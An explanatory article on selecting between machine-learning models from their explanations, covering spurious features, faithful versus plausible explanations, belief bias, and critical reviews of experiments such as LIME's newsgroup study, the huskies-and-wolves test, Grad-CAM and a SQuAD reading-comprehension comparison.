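# Choosing which model is safer to deploy from explanations: human judgement of generalisation and belief alignment

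## The choice and the terms it needs

Model selection from explanations means choosing between machine-learning models by looking at the reasons behind their predictions, usually because nobody can yet measure how the models will perform in use. A person sees each model's predictions, with an explanation of what each one was based on, and picks the model they expect to do better. Developers face this choice when they have several candidates and no labelled data from the setting where the model will be used. Researchers also stage it as an experiment to test whether a method of explanation helps people choose. In both cases, people have their own views of what counts as a good reason, and may favour the model whose reasons resemble theirs even when another would perform better.

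### Two classifiers and no labels

Suppose a company wants to sort restaurant reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. It has two classifiers (programs that assign each input to a category), both trained on film reviews, but no labelled restaurant reviews. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, built pairs like this. One classifier was trained on about 3,400 reviews from the film website IMDb. The other was trained on half as many, plus a rewritten version of each, in which a crowd worker had reversed the verdict and changed as little else as possible. Both are linear models, which give each word a positive or negative weight and add up the weights of the words in a review.

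The words with the largest weights in a linear model are easy to list. In models trained only on unaltered reviews, they included "romantic" for favourable reviews and "horror" for unfavourable ones, along with uninformative words such as "has" and "own". Training on the mixture broke these associations, because the workers had reversed the reviews' verdicts without changing such words. A person who thinks that a film's genre has little to do with its quality, and nothing to do with restaurants, would choose the classifier trained on the mixture.

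Kaushik and colleagues had labels for other kinds of text, so we can check that choice. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test data | Learned from original reviews only | Learned from original and rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews, unaltered | 85.1 | 83.7 |
| IMDb reviews, rewritten | 54.3 | 87.3 |
| Yelp reviews of businesses | 81.8 | 87.6 |
| Amazon product reviews | 74.7 | 77.1 |
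| Twitter posts | 61.2 | 66.5 |

A person who chose by the words would have picked the better model, while relying on accuracy on unaltered film reviews would have led them to the worse one. The result also held beyond linear models. Across five types of model and the three outside sources, adding the rewrites helped in fourteen of fifteen comparisons.

This is an easy case, though. A linear model consists entirely of its weights, so the listed words are certainly the ones that matter, and most of the words it shouldn't rely on are easy to spot. "Script" is less obvious. It also counted against a film, and someone who has read many complaints about scripts might accept it, but *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) lists "script" among the features that kept sentiment models from working outside their original subject, as "football"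 did for models that detect sexism.

### Why validation accuracy may not settle the choice

Validation accuracy is accuracy on data that the developers held out from training but drew from the same source. Generalisation here means how well a model performs on the data it will meet in use, though some writers apply the word to any unseen data, including held-out data. The two can differ under distribution shift, which is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data in use. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes a change in how common each answer is from a change in what the inputs look like given the answer. A model trained on film reviews would meet the first kind of change on a website whose users mostly complain, and the second kind where unfavourable reviews mention the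 waiter instead of the plot. In a medical example from *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), the training images of tissue come from three hospitals and the test images from a fourth. Traces of how a hospital stains or collects its slides may help a model at the first three hospitals and hurt it at the fourth.

Such traces are spurious features: input features that predict the answer in the training data but not in use. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes this exact by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. Write $y$ for the correct answer and $\perp$ for statistical independence. Then

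$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}.$$

During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none. Kaushik and colleagues prefer a causal definition, in which an association is spurious if it comes from confounding, such as a common cause, so changing the feature would not change the answer. Usually the same features are spurious under both definitions. The first is more useful for choosing a model, because a non-causal association that persists in deployment does not reduce accuracy.

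Nothing in the training data marks a feature as spurious. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows why with a toy problem in which robust and spurious features both follow Gaussian distributions and both vary with the label. A learner that sees only these examples cannot distinguish robust features from spurious ones, because both play similar parts in generating the data. Held-out data from the same source contain the same regularities, so using them raises a model's validation accuracy. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) adds the problem of data leakage, in which the training and validation data contain a signal that would not exist in use. It cites a dataset in which a patient's ID number correlated heavily with the category to be predicted. A person would object at once if an explanation listed the ID number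 as a reason for the prediction.

Validation accuracy can also barely differ between good models and bad ones, a problem called underspecification. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) describes it in medical imaging, where models with similar validation accuracy can differ substantially on data from elsewhere, often even between runs of the same training procedure. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, compared 278 small models that differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the order of their training data. Each model learned geometric relations among 5,175 cities and then a new task, computing the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. In each training example for the new task, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the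 rest of the world. The median model's accuracy was 0.89 on held-out problems of that kind, but accuracy on problems that mixed the two regions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The two scores correlated (r = 0.51), but most models scored near the maximum on the familiar problems whether or not they could do the mixed ones. The setting is artificial, and the gap between two real candidates may be far smaller.

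### Kinds of explanation

If accuracy figures aren't enough to choose between models, a person can look at what each model's predictions depend on. For a linear model, they can read this from the weights. Most current models require a separate explanation method, and these methods differ in what they show.

An attribution scores each part of an input, such as a word or image region, by its importance to the prediction. The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if a feature changed very slightly. The gradient can miss an important feature when the output has already levelled off. Integrated gradients addresses this by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral reference input to the actual one. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, uses only the model's inputs and outputs.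 It removes parts of the input at random, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a weighted sum to those outputs, with the copies nearest the original counting most. It then uses the weights in that sum as the scores.

Concept scores use larger units than words or pixels. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes concepts as properties that people can recognise, such as a visual pattern, and that a method extracts from the model's internal representations; the score is the concept's contribution to the prediction. Influential training examples are items from the training data that strongly shaped the model's behaviour, shown to the person unaltered. The remaining kind of explanation is a written reason, which a model may produce with its answer or a language model may supply afterwards.

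### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model's prediction depends on. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose a classifier labels a review that begins "A dull, slow horror film" as unfavourable, almost entirely because of the word "horror". An explanation that highlights "horror" is faithful but implausible. If the explanation highlights "dull" and "slow" instead, it is plausible but unfaithful, and it would lead people to approve a classifier that will also label favourable reviews of horror films as unfavourable.

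Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, however closely they examine it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation. They also argue that success at a task does not prove an explanation faithful. They give the example of an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better at the task, even though the highlights have no connection with how the system reached its answers. Similarly, when people pick the better of two models, their success shows that the explanations were useful for that choice, but does not show whether they were faithful.

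A strange explanation is ambiguous. If a heatmap highlights the background of a photograph, the model may have relied on the background, or the explanation method may have misrepresented a sound model. Dembinsky and colleagues note that people cannot confidently tell which. A person who guesses wrong will either reject a model that works or keep one that does not.

Some tests of faithfulness involve no human opinion. One common test erases the highlighted words and checks whether the prediction changes. Such tests measure degrees of faithfulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg think the field should stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question, because an explanation that simplifies a model will misreport it somewhere. Explanations written in words are the hardest case. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call language models' explanations of their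 own answers highly plausible and questionably faithful, partly because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how it reached that answer. The same doubt applies to the step-by-step reasoning that many models now write before they answer, which can omit factors that affected the answer, according to *State over Tokens* (2025).

### Belief bias and belief alignment

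Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of by its logic. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, brought the idea from psychology into the study of explanations, with this pair of arguments:

- All birds are animals. No animals can fly. Therefore no birds can fly.
- All cats are animals. No animals can fly. Therefore no cats can fly.

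Both arguments are valid, because if their premises were true, their conclusions would have to be true. People nevertheless call the argument about birds invalid more often. The arguments differ in their conclusions, since everyone knows that birds fly and cats do not. González and colleagues attribute the difference in people's judgements to a less believable premise, but that cannot be quite right, because both arguments share the one false premise, that no animals can fly.

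Applied to machine learning, belief bias is the tendency to judge a model by whether it matches one's beliefs. Time pressure makes this worse. Belief alignment is how closely a model's predictions and displayed reasons match what the person judging it would have expected, so it depends on who is judging. For example, Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson even though a doctor sees the flaw in it.

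Researchers mostly study these judgements with two kinds of experiment. In forward prediction, people see an input, often with an explanation, and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a model selection task, people see explanations from two models and choose the one they expect to perform better in use. Participants can do well in either task by relying on their own beliefs. When the model in a forward prediction experiment is nearly always right, they can answer the question themselves and ignore the explanation. In a selection task, they can simply prefer the sensible model if the other is plainly odd. González and colleagues point out that earlier selection experiments had made only such easy comparisons, so a good score could not show how much the participants had learned from the explanations.

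Someone comparing two models is therefore dealing with three questions, which are easy to answer as if they were one:

- Does the model match my beliefs?
- Is the explanation faithful?
- Will the model generalise?

A person can judge whether an explanation matches their beliefs by looking at it, but checking whether it is faithful requires tests on the model. Whether the model will generalise is a forecast until labelled data arrive from the place of use, and an explanation that is faithful and matches the person's beliefs does not guarantee that it will. For example, a classifier might treat "unpredictable" as praise, and an attribution might faithfully highlight the word. A reader of film reviews would agree with that reason, but the classifier would go wrong on car reviews, where "unpredictable" may describe the brakes. Conversely, a model that reads tissue slides might generalise by relying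 on a texture that no pathologist uses but that remains predictive at every hospital. If the explanation is unfaithful, even a close match between the displayed reasons and the person's beliefs is no evidence about what the model depends on.

### Safer and more accurate

González and colleagues are interested in the selection task because it resembles deciding which model is safer to deploy. In the task, people judge which model will perform better, but that model may not be the safer one. Safety depends on how much harm each error does and to whom, whereas accuracy counts all errors equally. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* describes a dataset of celebrity photographs in which very few men are blond, so models trained to recognise blond hair typically treat being a man as evidence against it. Such a model can score well overall while its errors fall mainly on blond men.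 Mistakes about hair colour do little harm, but the same pattern in a medical or hiring model would be harmful. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) ties spurious correlations to fairness, trustworthiness and security as well as to accuracy.

A person may also have good reason to prefer the less accurate model. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a system that recommends articles and becomes more accurate in validation by relying on features typical of clickbait. The operator wants readers to come back, but validation accuracy does not measure that, so the operator might sensibly choose a less accurate model that gives those features little weight.

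## The basic procedure: a sound model beside a plainly odd one

The simplest model selection task puts a sensible model beside one with an obvious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues ran such a task in 2016, in the paper that introduced LIME. They trained two classifiers to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and asked people which one would do better in the real world. The procedure has five steps:

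1. Train two models, and measure both on data like those they would meet in use. Keep the results from the participants.
2. Run an explanation method on each model's predictions for a pool of inputs.
3. Pick a few of those inputs, since nobody will read hundreds of explanations.
4. Show participants both models' predictions and explanations side by side.
5. Ask which model will perform better, and count the correct answers.

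### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME, as explained above, fits a weighted sum to a model's outputs on altered copies of an input. Suppose a post contains 80 different words. LIME represents it as a row of 80 ones, and makes each copy by turning some of the ones into zeros, which deletes those words. Write $z$ for the shortened post, $z'$ for its row of ones and zeros, and $f(z)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to one category, such as atheism. After several thousand copies, LIME fits a linear function $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, which has one weight per word, by making this sum as small as possible:

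$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original post $x$ and the copy, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance.

Eighty weights are too many to read, so LIME keeps only $K$ words. It selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then refits the weights of the selected words. A positive weight means the word raises the probability of the category. For images, LIME uses patches of similar pixels in place of words and greys them out instead of deleting them.

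The fit can be poor if the classifier's behaviour is far from linear even close to the original post. Some reasons also can't be expressed in this format. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that no set of patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint is everywhere. To test faithfulness, they trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. That is a good result, but the models were simple, and there is no known list of the words that mattered to the classifiers people compared in the experiment.

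### Picking which predictions to show

The same classifier can look more or less credible depending on which examples a person sees. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applied LIME to a classifier that separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% test accuracy. For one post, LIME returned the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time it ran. The paper calls these words relevant and says they make the model seem very credible. For another post, LIME returned uninformative words. Even the first list deserves some suspicion, since Netcom was an internet provider and "sternlight" looks like the surname of somebody who posted in the group.

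Ribeiro and colleagues' answer is submodular pick, a procedure that chooses a small, varied set of explanations. It starts from a table $W$ with a row for each post and a column for each word, where $W_{ij}$ is the size of word $j$'s weight in the explanation of post $i$. A word's overall importance is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, so words that help to explain many posts score highly. The coverage of a set of posts $V$ is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

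$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\, I_j.$$

Each word counts once, however many of the chosen posts it explains. Suppose the importance scores are 3 for "Posting", 2 for "Host", 2 for "God" and 1 for "Bible". Post A's explanation contains "Posting" and "Host", post B's contains "Posting" and "Bible", and post C's contains only "God". The procedure picks post A first because its words have the highest total score, 5. Post B's words total 4, but after A it would add only 1, for "Bible". Post C would add 2, so the procedure picks C next.

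Finding the best set is intractable for large collections, so the procedure repeatedly adds whichever post increases coverage most, until the set has as many posts as a person is willing to read. Coverage is submodular, which means a post never adds more to a larger set than it would to a smaller set inside it. For such functions, choosing the largest increase at each step always achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

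If an odd classifier relies on the same irrelevant word in many posts, the word gets a high importance score, so people are likely to see it.

### The newsgroup experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues took their posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 messages to internet discussion groups. Its messages about atheism and Christianity contain clues that have nothing to do with religion. The word "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are about atheism. Even with the headers deleted, a classifier can rely on the names of people who posted often.

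Both classifiers were support vector machines, which separate categories by drawing a boundary between them. One learned from the original messages, and the other from a version with many of the misleading features removed. To estimate how well the classifiers would perform in use, the researchers collected 819 atheist and 819 Christian web pages from directories of such websites. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

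| Test data | Learned from original messages | Learned from cleaned messages |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup messages held out from training | 94.0 | 88.6 |
| Atheist and Christian web pages | 57.3 | 69.0 |

Anyone who chose by accuracy on the held-out messages would have picked the wrong classifier. The two kinds of web page were equally common, so guessing would have scored 50%, and the classifier with 94% validation accuracy did only slightly better. The other classifier was sounder, but it scored only 69%, which might be a reason to deploy neither.

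The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They had a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. Each participant saw six documents, with up to six highlighted words per explanation. The researchers randomised the order of the documents and the side on which each classifier appeared. Participants then chose the classifier they thought would perform better in the real world and explained why.

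The experiment compared two ways of explaining predictions and two ways of picking documents, with 100 people in each of the four settings. The explanations came from either LIME or a greedy method that deletes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. The documents were chosen either by submodular pick or at random. With LIME and submodular pick, about 89% of people chose the better classifier, according to Ribeiro and colleagues' chart. With 100 people, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. People also did well in the other settings, but submodular pick gave much better results than random choice, and LIME gave better results than the greedy method with either way of picking documents. The order was similar in a test with simulated users.

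No group made the choice without explanations, so the experiment does not measure how much the explanations helped beyond the documents and predictions alone. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and did not notice the serious problems. The explanations therefore probably helped, though the people in that study had a different task.

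A few participants were confused and chose arbitrarily, but most said they decided because one classifier clearly used more meaningful words. In a follow-up, Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers to mark the words that the worse classifier should ignore, and retrained it without them over three rounds. The workers could see that something was wrong with the classifier without understanding it, and their changes made it considerably more accurate on the web pages. Different people worked on each round and took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under eleven minutes of work per classifier. People also agreed closely about what to remove. Of an average of 200 words, at least half of the users marked 174, and all of them marked 68.

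### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues' other well-known experiment used a single bad model. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labelled a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and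 answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers to determine who had identified snow as a possible feature.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At the end, three students still trusted the classifier but only two did not mention snow, so at least one must have mentioned snow and still trusted the classifier.

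This study's weakness is that it compared the same students before and after they saw the explanations, with no control group. The students had more time to think about the photographs, and being asked the same questions twice might have suggested that their first answers had missed something. A control group that looked at the ten photographs twice without explanations would have shown how many people changed their minds for such reasons. I expect the explanations account for much of the change in who mentioned snow, because they highlighted it, but we cannot tell from this study how large their effect was.

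The study also had no sound classifier, so a student who became suspicious of every algorithm after seeing a heatmap would have counted as a success. We cannot tell from the results whether students did this or learned to recognise bad models.

### Two image classifiers

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, asked people who saw only images to choose between two models. The models were VGG-16 and AlexNet, neural networks that recognise objects in photographs. VGG-16 was the better one, with a mean average precision of 79.09, against 69.20 for AlexNet. Mean average precision measures how well a model ranks the images that contain an object above those that don't.

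Grad-CAM produces a heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer. This layer consists of a set of grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. For a category with score $y$, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of $y$ over all $Z$ cells of each feature map $A^k$, and uses the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heatmap} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr).$$

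Setting negative values to zero leaves only the regions that raise the category's score. The heatmap is coarse, so Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied it by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that shows fine detail but produces nearly the same image for every category. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

They used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so participants could not tell from the predictions which network was more reliable. The 54 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, saw an explanation from each network and rated which one was more reliable, from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average rating was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

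People did favour the better network, but the older method already produced most of the effect. Selvaraju and colleagues report the averages without a margin of error, so the difference of 0.27 is hard to interpret. They conclude that the explanations help people trust a model that generalises better, but their accuracy figures come from the same collection of photographs that they used to fine-tune the networks, so the participants identified the network with higher validation accuracy. VGG-16 was the right answer every time, so anyone who liked the look of its heatmaps would have scored well.

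The follow-up paper *Grad-CAM++* (2017) showed 13 people pairs of heatmaps for 250 images, one from Grad-CAM and one from a modified version, and asked which better described the object. The modified version scored about 110 and the original 56, and the two performed similarly in about a third of cases. Both heatmaps came from the same VGG-16 network, so the preference could not reflect any difference in how well the model worked. The paper nevertheless takes it as evidence that the new method inspires more trust in the underlying model.

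### Weaker models without an obvious fault

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, ran a selection task in which the models' faults were less obvious. The models classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, and abstracts of scientific papers as computer science, mathematics or physics. For each dataset, they trained one good network and one weaker network of the same design.

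They made the weaker network differently for reviews and abstracts. For the reviews, they stopped training after one pass through the data, whereas the good network needed eight. For the abstracts, they trained the weaker network on the same number of examples as the good one but took each category from a single subfield: computation and language for computer science, dynamical systems for mathematics, and quantum physics for physics. They measured performance by macro-F1, which combines the share of a model's answers for a category that are right with the share of that category's members it finds, then averages over the categories. The good networks scored 0.90 on reviews and 0.94 on abstracts, and the weaker ones scored 0.81 and 0.85.

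Only the abstracts test generalisation in the sense that matters for deployment, because the weaker network had to handle subfields that were missing from its training data. For the reviews, ordinary validation accuracy would have shown which network was worse.

Each question showed one text that both networks had assigned to the same category, with up to three highlighted words or phrases for each network. Participants chose the more reasonable model and said whether they were confident. A correct choice scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if not, an incorrect choice scored −1 or −0.5, and no preference scored 0. Both networks had classified half of the 100 texts in each dataset correctly and the other half incorrectly. Three Mechanical Turk workers answered each question about reviews, and one graduate or postgraduate student in a relevant subject answered each question about abstracts.

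Besides LIME and random highlighting, the explanations came from four other methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the model's output score backwards through the network and divides it among the words. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between that score and the score for a blank input. Grad-CAM-Text adapts Grad-CAM to phrases, and the last method trains decision trees to imitate part of the network and highlights the phrases that the trees check. These are the average scores:

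| Explanation method | Reviews | Abstracts | Abstracts, both networks right | Abstracts, both networks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| LIME, words | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
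| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | 0.07 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Decision trees, phrases | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.22 | −0.03 |

On reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlighting, and the workers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. On abstracts, LRP and DeepLIFT helped somewhat when they highlighted phrases and both networks were right. Even these results are modest, because random highlights, which carry no information about which network is better, scored about as far below zero on abstracts as the best overall score was above it.

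LIME's scores contrast sharply with the 89% in the newsgroup experiment. The weaker networks had no fault as obvious as relying on "Posting", and a network trained on papers about language would presumably highlight words that seem reasonable for computer science. In the newsgroup experiment, people also read six documents before making their one choice, and submodular pick had selected these to show as much of each classifier's behaviour as possible. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's participants had to make each choice from a single text, so they might have missed a fault that six texts would have made clear.

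The participants also responded to things that had little to do with the quality of the reasons. They sometimes marked a model down for a phrase that ran from one sentence into the next. When two explanations were about equally sensible, they preferred the one with more highlighted phrases. This preference may explain why the decision trees did so badly, because the better network's tree usually picked out only a few highly relevant phrases.

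### Choosing by familiarity

Two participants in the newsgroup experiment could both choose the classifier trained on cleaned messages, but for different reasons. The first might notice that "Posting" and "Host" come from message headers, which websites don't have, and conclude that the other classifier would lack its most useful words there. The second might prefer the classifier whose words look like the ones she would have used herself. Both would score a point, but only the first would have judged how well the classifiers generalise. Their written reasons might not show this difference, since both could truthfully say that one classifier used more meaningful words.

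The 89% score doesn't show whether participants would notice when a familiar-looking model was the worse choice, because everyone saw the same pair of classifiers, and the better one had the familiar-looking reasons. Adding participants would not fix this. Familiarity is a reasonable guide here, since people know a good deal about religion and so find header words odd. But if everyone chose by familiarity alone, they would do just as well on this pair and fail completely on one where the better classifier had the stranger reasons.

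With Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's decision trees, the better network had the shorter explanations, and people tended to choose the other network. This hints that explanations may lead people to choose the worse model, but the result concerns the length of an explanation rather than whether its content is believable. González and colleagues tested the role of belief more directly in a 2021 reading-comprehension experiment by making the weaker model look reasonable too.

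## When both models look reasonable

González and colleagues asked people to compare one good model with two rivals. One rival followed an absurd rule, and the other did the same job as the good model but made more mistakes. Picking whichever model looked sensible would work against the absurd rival, as it had in the newsgroup experiment, but might not against the less accurate one.

### The three models

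All three models do reading comprehension, which means finding the answer to a question in a passage of text. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of about 150,000 questions and answers based on Wikipedia articles. One question asks when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, and the passage gives the answer as the 9th century.

González and colleagues call their models HIGH, MEDIUM and LOW. Each is a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

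- HIGH is a standard BERT model, fine-tuned (trained further) to answer the SQuAD questions.
- MEDIUM is TinyBERT, a smaller network that learned by imitating a larger one, fine-tuned on the same questions.
- LOW is a standard BERT model, fine-tuned to pick the first place in the passage where the question's last word appears. Asked when the word "Norman" was first recorded, it would answer "recorded".

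The researchers scored the models by F1, which here measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the right answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that belong to the right answer and the share of the right answer's words that the model gives. If the right answer is "9th century" and a model gives "medieval Latin, 9th century", these shares are 1/2 and 1, and F1 is 0.67. HIGH scored 0.79 and LOW scored 0.17. MEDIUM scored about 20 points below HIGH, or roughly 0.59.

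LOW had learned its rule well, with an F1 of about 0.90 at finding the question's last word. A few lines of code could apply the same rule, but the researchers wanted to test gradient-based explanations, which require a neural network.

### Choosing between the models

The experiment compared two attribution methods, gradients and integrated gradients. Each model picks one word as the start of its answer and another as the end. For each choice, the display highlighted the ten words with the highest attribution scores, and the two sets often overlapped.

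Participants saw the same question and passage with highlights from HIGH and from one of its rivals, in random order. They were told that the highlights were the most important words in each model's decision, and asked which model was more likely to perform best. Every condition used the same 120 questions. The 48 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, judged 30 questions each, for a total of 1,440 judgements. If they were split evenly, each combination of rival and method had 12 participants and 360 judgements.

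The figures are the share of judgements in which people chose HIGH.

| Comparison | Gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| HIGH against LOW | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| HIGH against MEDIUM | 0.85 | 0.52 |

The score of 0.52 is within the margin of error of 0.50, the score expected from guessing. The methods differed statistically significantly against MEDIUM (p < 0.001) but not against LOW.

If González and colleagues had tested only LOW, they would have found that both methods work. A developer might then have picked integrated gradients, which scored slightly higher and has the better theoretical justification. But with MEDIUM as the rival, people using integrated gradients would have done no better than chance at finding the stronger model.

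### What participants wrote about the weaker model

After each choice, participants described how the worse model would fail. González and colleagues read all the comments and sorted them into five categories. Two categories were for irrelevant highlights, either in the question or around the answer. Two were for missing highlights, as when a question asked for a year and the model had highlighted no years. The last was for generic comments, such as "Model B is wrong and model A is correct".

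When the other model was LOW, about 70–80% of comments were generic with both methods, which suggests that people chose easily and without much thought. When it was MEDIUM, about half of the comments on gradients were still generic and about 15% complained of irrelevant words. With integrated gradients, about half complained of irrelevant words.

Those complaints are about whichever model each participant had judged to be worse. With integrated gradients, participants chose the wrong model as worse 48% of the time, so nearly half of the comments in that condition must be criticisms of HIGH rather than MEDIUM.

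Some comments also show that people judged the highlights by how tidy they were. One participant thought both models had found the right words, but that one was less likely to choose correctly because it had also highlighted more irrelevant words. This is a guess about how the model works. A network can give some weight to punctuation or filler words and still answer correctly, and a faithful attribution would highlight those words.

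### Predicting the models' answers

González and colleagues also ran a forward prediction experiment, in which 123 other workers tried to predict what HIGH or LOW would answer. Each person predicted a single model's answers to 35 questions, with highlights from one method or with none. They marked the shortest piece of text they thought matched the model's answer. The display then locked their choice and showed the model's actual answer, so they could learn from experience.

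Half of the conditions used passages with an added distractor sentence. These sentences come from earlier research and are written to mislead reading-comprehension models but not people. They lowered HIGH's F1 from 0.79 to 0.66. A participant who predicts the right answer when the distractor has misled the model is probably relying on their own reading of the passage.

Accuracy with both kinds of highlights rose after about 15 questions, so González and colleagues treated each person's first 15 as training and left them out of the main results. An appendix gives the results with those questions included. The results measure how often people correctly predicted the model's answer.

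| Model and passages | No highlights | Gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradients, all 35 questions | Integrated gradients, all 35 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGH, original | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| HIGH, with distractors | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| LOW, original | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| LOW, with distractors | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

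In the main results, the better method depends on the model. Integrated gradients did better for HIGH on the original passages, the usual setup for such an experiment. Gradients did better for LOW, by 0.11 on the original passages and 0.09 on those with distractors. González and colleagues conclude that testing only a good model can lead researchers to recommend the wrong method.

This reversal depends on leaving out the first 15 questions. With all 35 included, gradients did better in every row. The researchers also chose the cut-off after seeing where accuracy rose, so the reversal is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the cut-off in advance. The two sets of results do support the conclusion that integrated gradients took longer to learn. People who saw them must have predicted LOW's answers very badly at first, because their accuracy was so much lower over all 35 questions than over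 the last 20.

The highlights did help people set aside their own answers. Without highlights, people asked to predict LOW's answers gave the right answer 48% of the time and LOW's answer 16% of the time. They did not work out LOW's rule, even after seeing its answer to every question. With gradient highlights, they gave the right answer 6% of the time and LOW's answer 69% of the time.

Belief bias is a less convincing explanation of how people without highlights dealt with HIGH. HIGH answered about 75% of the questions correctly, so anyone who answered every question correctly would have predicted HIGH's answer about 75% of the time. People without highlights predicted it 45% of the time and gave the right answer only 46% of the time, even though the passages were short and the questions were factual. They may not have been trying very hard, which González and colleagues suggest as one reason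 for the poor results with LOW. Highlights may therefore have helped partly by showing people where in the passage to look. SQuAD answers are usually short, so ten highlighted words could easily include the whole answer.

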